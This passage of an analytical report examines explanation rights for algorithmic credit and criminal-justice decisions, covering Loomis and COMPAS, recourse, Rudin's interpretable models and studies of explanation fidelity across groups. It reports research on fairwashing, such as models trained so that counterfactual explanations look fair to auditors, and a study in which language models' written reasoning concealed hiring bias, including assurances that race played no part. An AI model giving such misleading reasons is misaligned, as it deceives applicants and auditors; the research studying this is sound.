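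Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a third right, which lets people seriously affected by a decision obtain an explanation of its main elements and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring and some tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending, so unlike Colorado's law, the article covers some uses of AI in criminal justice. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

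Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list, but left Article 86's date unchanged. Under that proposal, the right would apply before the sections defining the systems it covers. In the meantime, borrowers have the other two rights, but defendants have less protection.

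### A sentence based on a secret score

The leading American case on secret risk scores went against the defendant. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

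Loomis could see his scores and the answers that went into them, but nobody in the courtroom could see how COMPAS weighed those answers, because its owner, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than individuals, and that COMPAS took sex into account.

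In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs to COMPAS, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider the scores when deciding, for example, whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor. The difference between the permitted and prohibited uses is small, since a judge who finds a defendant too risky to supervise in the community has largely decided on prison.

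The court also required written warnings in any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores. Judges must be told that the tool's owner keeps secret how it weighs factors, that the scores rely on group data, and that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. They must also be told that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that it was designed for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing. A judge who reads the warnings knows that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* gave similar reasons for doubting that the warnings would make judges more sceptical in any useful way.

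Checking the inputs to a score can be of little use without knowing how the model weighs them. *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (Wexler, 2018) describes a New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a high COMPAS score despite an excellent record. Rodríguez found that an official had answered one of the questions wrongly. Without the weights, he could not show how much the wrong answer had mattered, so he had no strong argument for redoing the assessment. His case counts against the reasoning in *Loomis*, which treats checking the inputs as a substitute for knowing the method.

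The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and the ruling still stands in Wisconsin. Other courts have required more disclosure. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a judge violated due process by using a risk assessment to set probation conditions while refusing to let the defendant see all of it. The decision is unpublished and so carries limited weight. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted the defence access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program, under conditions that protected the owner's secrets. The case did not concern risk scores, but it suggests that courts can protect a company's trade secret and still allow a defendant's challenge.

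### The same reason, at very different prices

Recourse is a good test of the promise behind all these rules, because it asks whether a person can do anything with a true explanation. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 0.5 × income − debt

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 10.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 24 |
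| Debt | 7 | 9 |
| Score | 15 − 7 = 8 | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| Extra income needed | 4 | 14 |
| As a share of current income | 13% | 58% |
| Or debt to pay off | 2 | 7 |

Both applicants receive notices saying that their income is too low. The lender can arrive at that reason by comparing each applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, a method the commentary on Regulation B accepts. If those people earn 40 and owe 10 on average, the first applicant gets 5 fewer points than they do for income and the second gets 8 fewer. Both applicants do better than average on debt, so income is the only factor on which either falls short.

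The notices are faithful, specific and lawful, but they omit most of what the applicants need to know. They don't show that one applicant would need only a modest pay rise to get a loan, while the other would have to increase her income by more than half. Nor do they mention that paying off debt would also work, and would help twice as much per dollar as extra income, because the lender had no reason to list debt as a problem. A counterfactual explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested would give each applicant her own figure.

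Suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants in each of two groups are rejected, and that the rejected people in group A resemble the first applicant while those in group B resemble the second. The demographic parity gap is zero and every explanation is perfectly faithful. Yet rejected applicants in one group would need an average of 4,000 dollars more income to be approved, while those in the other would need 14,000 dollars more. Neither an audit of decisions nor an audit of fidelity would reveal this difference. Popoola and Sheppard list unequal ability to act on an explanation as one source of unfair explanations, separate from any mismatch between the explanation and the model.

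In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) wrote software that searches for the easiest set of changes that would reverse a decision, without changing inputs such as age that nobody can control. Using the German Credit dataset, they showed that the difficulty of reversing a decision can differ between men and women to whom a model assigns similar risks. This can happen because people differ in which inputs they can change and by how much.

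Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, proposed addressing the problem during training. They measured recourse as a rejected person's distance from the model's boundary between approval and rejection, averaged it within each group, and penalised the model for any difference between the averages. This reduced the difference while largely preserving the model's performance. As with fidelity, though, a model could also close the gap by making recourse harder for the advantaged group, for instance so that the first applicant also needs 14,000 dollars.

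Distance also measures effort poorly, because changing one input can change another. If the first applicant has to borrow 1,000 dollars for a car to take a better-paid job, her debt rises to 8 and she needs 6,000 dollars of extra income instead of 4,000. If one group lives further from jobs and public transport, its members will face more of these knock-on effects, even if the model places both groups at the same distance. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, defined fair recourse in a way that counts such effects, and showed that a model can make fair predictions without offering fair recourse. They also asked whether it is sometimes better to change something outside the model. In this example, adding a bus route might help more than adding a penalty term.

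In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained models on loan and violent-crime data so that standard search methods would find that different groups needed similar-sized changes to get a better decision. After a tiny adjustment to the inputs, the same methods found much smaller changes, up to 20 times smaller for some subgroups. A lender could make that adjustment for favoured applicants and still look fair to an auditor. The result shows that this is possible, but not that any lender does it.

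All of these studies used a model and a dataset to calculate how much applicants would have to change. None followed rejected borrowers to see what they tried to change or whether it worked, so how unequal recourse is in practice remains unknown. Even an exact figure can go out of date. If the lender raises its pass mark from 10 to 12 while the first applicant is looking for a better job, she will need 8,000 dollars more instead of 4,000. A lender could promise to honour the original figure for six months, but it would then be lending based on a model it no longer trusts.

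### Notices that comply without helping

A sceptic can accept that these legal rights exist and still doubt that they do much for the people who hold them. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so an applicant whose notice lists "length of residence" may have to guess whether she has moved too often or too recently. If a lender lists "income" for both applicants in the example above, no rule requires it to include the figures 4,000 and 14,000.

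SmarterArticles collects several papers from 2026 with similar criticisms of European law. In a systematic review, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber find that most research meant to connect legal duties with technical explanation methods fails to do so. A legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot show a person whether the decision about them was wrong.

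That last argument is sound for errors in an applicant's data, but not for errors in the model. In the credit card example, the model put the risk of default at 24 percent. If the applicant's real risk were 10 percent, SHAP would still attribute the same points to credit use and late payments, because its numbers describe the model and not the applicant. She could use them to discover that the bank had recorded a late payment by mistake, but not to show that the model gives late payments too much weight.

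Individual explanations help people challenge the facts used to judge them, but are much less useful for challenging how the model weighs those facts. Challenging the weighing requires data on outcomes for many people, which regulators, researchers and litigants can sometimes obtain but a rejected applicant cannot. Defenders of explanation rights can accept this division, but they cannot reasonably claim that a well-drafted notice is enough for an applicant to challenge the model itself.

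Supporters of this view have a better answer to the complaint about vague notices, which is that lenders choose to be vague. The lender in the example could quickly calculate the figures of 4,000 and 14,000. For a black-box model, the search takes more work and may turn up several routes to approval, but software for it has existed for years. Lenders may object that applicants would game the figures, for instance by moving a debt to a relative for a month. That is a real risk with inputs that are easy to fake, but it is a weak reason to withhold the income figure, since an applicant who really earns more is usually better able to repay.

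The right to a human review needs a similar fix. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on Colorado's rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough if the person cannot identify the grounds for the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. Thornhill also asked for records of what human reviewers actually considered. Without them, nobody could tell whether a reviewer had reopened the file or just glanced at the score and confirmed it.

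A duty to explain can also protect people who never read the notices. A lender that must give accurate reasons for every rejection has to test its explanation method, and its staff may find a faulty input before any applicant does. The Senate committee hoped in 1976 that the duty would deter prejudice, and the same reasoning can be applied to error. This argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives, not a measured effect, and it is weakest where enforcement is light.

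Even with better notices, people with more time, stronger language skills and more confidence would find it easier to understand a notice, gather documents and file a dispute. Popoola and Sheppard use the term epistemic fairness for the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations, and report that no existing metric measures it. If two groups have the same number of errors and receive identical, perfectly faithful notices, but 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B follow up, group A will get twice as many errors corrected. Lenders could reduce that difference by checking the entries behind a rejection before they send it, which would help applicants who never file a dispute.

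## The view that black boxes should be replaced, not explained

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argued that courts and lenders should replace their black boxes, and that explaining them only prolongs bad practice. She believes that models for high-stakes decisions can usually be simple enough to fit on one page without losing accuracy. With a model that simple, rejected loan applicants could dispute the model's weights as well as the facts in their files.

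### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

If a surrogate model agreed with a lender's black box about every possible applicant, the lender could use the surrogate instead. If the lender still needs the black box, the surrogate must disagree with it about at least one possible applicant. A surrogate that agrees 90 percent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the underwriter can't tell which. Rudin concludes that the underwriter can't trust the explanations or the black box itself. Rudin considers this risk avoidable in decisions about people because an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists and serves as its own explanation.

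The argument works best against surrogates that stand in for the whole model. A statement about a single case can be both simple and exactly true, however complicated the model is. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with 2,000 dollars less debt, it can confirm this by running the black box on the altered application. Rudin finds counterfactual explanations like this one inadequate because the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant, and she may not know until she tries. That is a fair complaint about usefulness, but it doesn't make the statement false.

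Two of Rudin's other objections apply even when explanations are accurate. A judge often has information that the model doesn't use. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't sensibly adjust the score when the offence is very serious.

Long questionnaires also create more chances for mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries at random, about 73 percent of assessments will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, about 3 percent will. Many of the mistakes would not change the score, but because the formula is secret, people like Glenn Rodríguez cannot tell whether a mistake in their assessment changed theirs.

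### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known evidence is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It reads in full:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

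A program called CORELS found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida, which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica had used to study COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, set λ at 0.005 when they compared the program with COMPAS. At that price, a rule stays only if it removes at least half a percentage point of errors. Over ten test sets, the rule lists were right about 66.5 percent of people on average and COMPAS about 66.0 percent. Results varied by almost 2 points from one test set to another, so this is a tie. The two also shared a fault: both wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for Black defendants than for white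 ones.

The records have flaws, but the same flaws affected both tools. A bigger limitation is that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it is not a complex machine-learning model. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The tie is therefore good evidence that courts don't need to buy a secret formula, but it shows little about complex models. Rudin cites two earlier comparisons that do address them, in which interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning.

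Anyone who reads the rules can also object to them. Among 19-year-olds with no record, they flag men but not women, so they use sex, a protected attribute. (Rudin describes the model as using only age and past crimes, though a table in the same paper lists sex as optional.) They also flag a 22-year-old with two prior offences but not a 24-year-old with three. A defence lawyer could quickly raise either point from the rules themselves, whereas Eric Loomis had to object to the use of sex in COMPAS without knowing how much it counted.

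Rudin gives a reason to expect simple models to do well in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Rudin presents this as a theory and supports it with the observation that very different methods often score about the same. But models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals, so a court that chooses the readable model may also change whom it flags.

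### Interpretable models on lending data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's group instead submitted an interpretable model, which won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

More recent comparisons use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Several include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so an analyst can plot the effect of each input. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) compares an EBM with logistic regression and XGBoost on loans from the US platform Lending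 Club. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of methods for data in tables, includes the German Credit dataset. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses a standard set of Taiwanese credit records.

| Data | Logistic regression | EBM | Boosted trees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 | Schwartz and colleagues |
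| German Credit | – | 0.782–0.790 | 0.771–0.796 | *TabArena* |
| Taiwan | 0.719 | – | 0.775 | Kanziga and colleagues |

On Lending Club and German Credit, the EBM predicts about as well as the black-box models. The German Credit scores each have a margin of about 0.02, which is wider than the differences between methods. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might outperform the EBM. On the Taiwan data, logistic regression ranks roughly 6 more of every 100 pairs of borrowers in the wrong order than XGBoost does. Logistic regression is one of the least flexible interpretable models, and an EBM might make fewer of these errors.

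The newest black boxes provide evidence against Rudin's view that the choice of method makes little difference on data of this kind. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. On average, the best were TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. Each network takes in a lender's past loans together with the new applications and predicts defaults in one pass. The networks' advantage was largest on data with few records or few defaults. They are also unusually hard to explain, because each prediction can depend on every past loan the lender supplies.

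Interpretable models have improved too. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) introduces an additive model, related to the EBM, that ranked in the top third of 32 methods on a general benchmark. The paper also reports that the model's additive structure helped when the test data differed from the training data, as might happen when a lender's applicants change after a recession. But some methods still ranked higher, and some of the model's terms combine several inputs, which makes it harder to read.

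An additive model with 87 curves is barely interpretable in practice. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow. Schwartz and colleagues cut their EBM from 87 inputs to 10 without losing much accuracy. They also noticed that one of its terms, which combined income with loan size, treated high earners with small loans as riskier than low earners with large ones. Removing all such combined terms lowered one measure of performance by at most 0.4 percent. Rudin expects analysts to improve interpretable models in this way, by spotting absurd patterns and removing them.

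Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise, a logistic regression plus a correction from a black box. For each person they calculated

interpretable share = regression's prediction / (regression's prediction + size of the correction)

and treated anyone below 0.7 as mainly the black box's case. They tested this on survey data from four East African countries, where the model predicted who had a bank account, because no public African data on defaults recorded enough about protected groups. The share of people below 0.7 was 18 points higher among rural than urban respondents, and 32 points higher among people with no more than primary education than among the rest. A lender that adopted the compromise could therefore create an explanation disparity of the kind that worries Dai and colleagues.

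But part of the gap comes from the formula. A correction of 0.03 gives an interpretable share of 96 percent if the regression's prediction is 0.80, but only 63 percent if it is 0.05. If the regression gives someone a low probability of having an account, their interpretable share is more likely to fall below 0.7, even if the black box changes their prediction no more than anyone else's. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this property of the ratio.

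How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on who bears the errors. The invented lender's black box misjudged 10 percent of people, and after review 51.5 errors per 1,000 people remained in group A and 56 in group B. If the lender switched to an interpretable model whose reasons were always faithful, and officers caught half of its errors, group B would be better off as long as the new model misjudged fewer than 11.2 percent of people. Group A would be better off only if that figure were below 10.3 percent. Between the two thresholds, the change would help group B and harm group A, and above 11.2 percent it would harm both.

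### Reading a model and missing its mistakes

That calculation assumes that people spot errors in a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, but the model used either two inputs or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

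In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed the model.

The researchers also included apartments the model was bound to misprice. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

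In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. The fourth, with 800 people, suggests why. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model, except when a message on the screen pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who were busy with the formula's numbers probably overlooked the odd apartment.

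If loan officers behaved the same way, Rudin's remedy could make outcomes worse. Suppose the interpretable model is as accurate as the invented lender's black box, but officers catch only 40 percent of its errors because the formula distracts them. Then 60 errors per 1,000 remain in each group, which makes the groups equal but leaves both worse off than before.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about lending or bail. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and the black box came without an explanation. A screen full of SHAP values might distract people as much as a formula does. A lender could also easily adopt the remedies, by asking officers for their own view first or by flagging unusual applications.

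Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had read the model's formula and noticed how much weight it gave to bathrooms, so they could choose an apartment that it would misprice, which supports Rudin's view. An interpretable model may help the person who checks it before launch more than the person who uses it all day.

### Firms that guard their models

People who could check a model before launch often don't get to see it. Besides the obstacles that secrecy creates for defendants, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) points out that no independent body guarantees the accuracy or fairness of secret commercial risk tools. Rudin admits that openness would hurt the firms, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if anyone could work out the score on paper. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this.

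Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. But somebody has to find that model, and the firm selling the black box has an incentive not to look hard. A milder proposal would require firms to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least oblige them to try, and a rival or an academic could expose a firm that had made a poor attempt. Rudin would also let governments or charities pay once for a model and publish it. The PSA, which a charitable foundation developed and whose point tables are public, shows that this can work in courts.

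Many large banks build their own lending models and don't want competitors to copy them. A bank could use an interpretable model and still keep it secret. Its underwriters, auditors and regulator could then read the model, but a rejected applicant could not, so she would be no better able to challenge its weights than she is now.

### Whether an explanation can show that a model does not discriminate

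Looking for race or sex in a black box's lists of reasons does not detect discrimination through proxy features. In the earlier example, a model without information about group membership still recommended fewer approvals in group B, because fewer of its members had long credit histories. Every rejected applicant could receive a faithful notice that listed "short credit history" and made no reference to the group. The notices would be identical whether the lender chose this input because it predicts repayment or to keep group B out.

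Surrogates can mislead even about which inputs a model uses. If two inputs always rise and fall together, a rule based on one can make the same predictions as a rule based on the other. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used a simple case of this kind in *How do I fool you?* to prove that a surrogate can match all of a model's predictions without using the input the model relies on.

An explanation can also wrongly suggest that a black box depends on race. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race and that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. The fitted model could therefore have given weight to race even if COMPAS did not.

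Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly. In their account, fair reasoning depends on what would happen if someone's race were different and the relevant facts stayed the same. Observed data cannot show this without assumptions about cause and effect.

This seems right for proxies. If everyone in group A lives in one postcode and everyone in group B in another, a model that uses group membership and one that uses the postcode could make identical predictions about every person on record. No analysis of those predictions could then show which model made them.

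But an auditor who can run the model can also test it on applications that aren't in the records. She can take an application from group B, change only the entry for group membership, and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the model uses group membership directly. If it never does over thousands of applications, she has good evidence that the model doesn't. This test requires no theory of causes, so the survey's claim is too strong when the question is only whether a model uses race itself as an input.

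Neither the test nor an interpretable model will show whether the postcode is a fair input or a stand-in for the group. A reader of the three rules from Broward County can see that they use sex, but not whether a person's number of prior offences reflects what that person did or how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood.

The survey also overstates some of its evidence. Popoola and Sheppard write that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that no axiomatic post hoc method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem in that paper, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, shows only that explanations can be made to look fair when the model is not, and the paper also proposes more robust explanation methods. Popoola and Sheppard also credit Begley and colleagues with documenting worse explanations for demographic minorities. That paper, *Explainability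 for Fair Machine Learning* (2020), mainly presents a way to divide a model's overall unfairness among its inputs, so it should not count as evidence of a fidelity gap.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether misleading explanations work on people with legal training. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students clearly favoured excluding race and gender, and most often wanted to include past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored past jail terms and missed court dates. Of the 47 students, 41 each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

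| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two favoured facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two favoured facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between 10 and 70 percent is too large to be due to chance alone. The students relied on whether race and gender appeared in the list, a check that fails when the list contains proxies instead. All three explanations were excellent by the usual measure of fidelity, agreement with the model's predictions, so an audit for fidelity gaps could pass the two that misled the students.

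The other six students could ask the explanation software questions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but asking how a model treats each group is a more sensible test than checking whether its reasons mention a forbidden attribute.

### Language models that give their own reasons

A language model that judges applicants can also write out its reasons without a separate explanation method, but those reasons are as hard to verify as any others. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had several language models decide whom to interview for a job, using CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective,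 interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. The researchers found it by changing the CVs and comparing the decisions, as an auditor could with any black box. The size or direction of the bias could differ for loans or bail, but the study gives lenders reason to doubt a language model's assurances that race played no part, like those Claude Sonnet 4.6 added to its explanations of law-school rejections.

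### Where the disagreement lies

Dai and colleagues, the defenders of explanation rights and Rudin disagree partly about facts. One is whether explanations are worse for some groups. If the gaps are rare or tiny, Dai and colleagues have much less to worry about, but Rudin would still object to explanations that are equally unreliable for everyone. Another is whether German Credit and COMPAS, the data researchers usually use, can reveal such gaps or show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. What people do with explanations also matters. If underwriters and judges ignore them, bad explanations do little harm at that stage, and the case for good ones rests on what applicants and defendants can do with them. If people overlook errors even in a formula they can read, as many did with the three-bathroom apartment, replacing the black box will protect fewer people than Rudin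 hopes.

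## Are explanations less accurate for some groups?

Two 2022 studies, one by Dai and colleagues and one by Balagopalan and colleagues, measured whether explanations are less accurate for some groups. The results depended on the data, the model and the definition of fidelity. Gaps between groups ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, and the smaller group did not always get the worse explanations.

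### Scoring a single explanation

For some models, an analyst can check an explanation against a known answer. For logistic regressions, Dai and colleagues checked whether the explanation names the inputs with the largest weights:

top-k agreement = number of inputs on both top-k lists / k

Dai and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the model's top five features that also appear in the explanation's top five. As a smaller example with three features, suppose a lender's model gives the most weight to late payments, credit use and income, and the explanation lists late payments, credit use and age of accounts. Two of the three match, so the agreement is 67 percent.

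A neural network has no such list of weights. For these models, the researchers made small random changes to every input outside the explanation's top five and recorded how far the prediction moved:

prediction gap = average of |original prediction − prediction after the changes|

If an explanation includes the inputs that matter, changing the others should make little difference to the prediction, so a small prediction gap means high fidelity. For example, a model might give a credit card applicant a 24 percent risk of default, with an explanation that lists credit use and late payments. Suppose that randomly changing her other inputs three times gives risks of 25, 22 and 24 percent. The prediction gap is then (1 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1 percentage point. If the explanation had left out late payments, that input would have been changed too. The three risks might then be 30, 20 and 26 percent, a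 gap of 4 points.

To measure stability, the researchers changed all the inputs slightly and compared the explanations instead of the predictions:

instability = average, over the altered copies, of the summed absolute changes in the attributions

SHAP gave this applicant 11.5 points for credit use and 7.5 for late payments. If one near-copy of her gets 11 and 8, the changes add up to 1. If another gets 9 and 10, they add up to 5. Her instability is the average of these totals, 3. Inconsistency is calculated the same way, but from repeated runs on an unaltered case. The researchers measured sparsity by counting the inputs with an attribution above 0.01.

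The prediction gap also depends on how much the model's prediction changes when a person's data changes slightly. In a logistic regression, the same change in the data that raises one applicant's predicted risk from 50 to 55 percent would raise another's from 5 to only 6 percent. If more members of one group have predicted risks near 50 percent, that group will tend to have larger prediction gaps even when its explanations are just as good.

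### Comparing whole groups

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity mainly as the share of people for whom the surrogate and the black box make the same yes-or-no prediction. They summarised the differences between groups in two ways:

largest gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

mean gap between groups = average absolute difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

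Suppose fidelity is 95 percent for the 800 people in group A, 90 percent for the 100 in group B and 70 percent for the 100 in group C. Overall fidelity is 92 percent, so the largest gap from average is group C's, at 22 points. The three pairs of groups differ by 5, 25 and 20 points, so the mean gap between groups is 16.7 points.

If groups A and C swapped sizes, overall fidelity would fall to 74.5 percent and the largest gap from average would shrink to 4.5 points, even though nobody's explanation had improved. The mean gap between groups would still be 16.7 points. An auditor who checks only the gap from average can therefore miss a large group with poor explanations.

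### What Dai and colleagues found

Dai and colleagues compared the sexes in German Credit and Student Performance (records on Portuguese secondary-school students), and racial groups in COMPAS. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of five random splits of each dataset. They then applied six explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, MAPLE (which also fits simple local models) and three methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as each input changes.

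Of the 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5 percent) showed a statistically significant difference. Of the 36 combinations of method, model and dataset, 56 percent had a significant difference on at least one measure.

| Significant differences | Logistic regression (of 30) | Neural network (of 24) | Total (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Student Performance | 1 | 5 | 6 |
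| COMPAS | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Dai and colleagues concluded that complex models are more prone to differences in explanation quality between groups, but the evidence is mixed. Neural networks accounted for 7 of the 11 significant differences in prediction gap and 4 of the 5 in stability. Across all measures, however, the rate of significant differences was 21 percent for neural networks and 17 percent for logistic regression, and on German Credit logistic regression did much worse.

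Another 11 of the 30 differences were in sparsity, which Dai and colleagues do not treat as a fault in itself. Without sparsity, 19 of 126 comparisons (15 percent) were significant. Only one of the 19 was in consistency, for LIME on German Credit, where the explanations hardly varied between runs for either sex.

### How much could be chance

Each comparison tests five averages for one group against five for the other, with one pair from each split of the data. If the groups never differed, about 5 of the 162 comparisons would still be significant at the 5 percent threshold by chance. That is fewer than 5 percent of 162, which is about 8, because a ranking test on ten numbers can produce only certain p-values, and the chance of one below 0.05 is 3.2 percent. The 30 significant results are well above what chance would produce, so some of the differences are probably real.

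It is much harder to tell which differences are real. Dai and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests. A common one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. No differences remain significant when it is applied to their published p-values with a 5 percent limit. This is largely because the study used five splits, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.008. That value occurs when every average for one group exceeds every average for the other. Ten splits could have produced far smaller p-values.

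The 30 findings are also not independent, because the splits reuse the same people and several methods behave almost identically on a logistic regression. For example, LIME and two of the gradient methods all have a p-value of 0.032 for the prediction gap on German Credit.

That result also shows the weakness of the prediction gap. The simplest gradient method always ranks the inputs of a logistic regression by their weights, so its top five are correct for everyone, and top-five agreement showed no difference between the sexes (p = 1.0). Yet the prediction gaps for the same explanations differed significantly between men and women. Unless the difference is due to chance, it must come from the model or the applicants, because the explanations were equally correct for both sexes. Dai and colleagues' claim that a fidelity gap always indicates a problem with the explanation method is therefore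 too strong, at least for this measure.

### Gaps from under 1 point to over 20

Balagopalan and colleagues reported the sizes of the gaps, which matter more for decisions than whether the gaps are statistically significant. They used four datasets: US census records (Adult), law student records, intensive-care records (MIMIC), and records of 6,150 criminal defendants. The table gives their results for LIME, in percentage points.

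| Prediction and groups | Logistic regression: largest gap from average | Neural network: largest gap from average | Neural network: mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by sex | 0.8 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 2.0 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps are smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear formula fits a nearly linear model well. A neural network's output can curve sharply near a particular person's data, and a linear formula fits that curve poorly.

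In the income data, explanations were less accurate for men than for women. With only two groups, the largest gap from average equals the difference between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. The largest gap from average was 6.9, about a third of the 20.6 difference between the groups, so the better-served group made up about a third of the records. In this dataset, women are that third.

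The size of the gap between groups depends as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of data. If the black box estimates someone's chance of a high income at 51 percent and LIME estimates it at 49, they disagree on the yes-or-no prediction despite being only 2 points apart. They would agree if the estimates were 95 and 55 percent, which are 40 points apart. On the income data, the gap between the sexes was 20.6 points for yes-or-no agreement but 3.0 for AUC, which here measures how well the surrogate ranks people by the black box's predictions. The gap was 0.8 points for average signed error, in which opposite errors cancel out.

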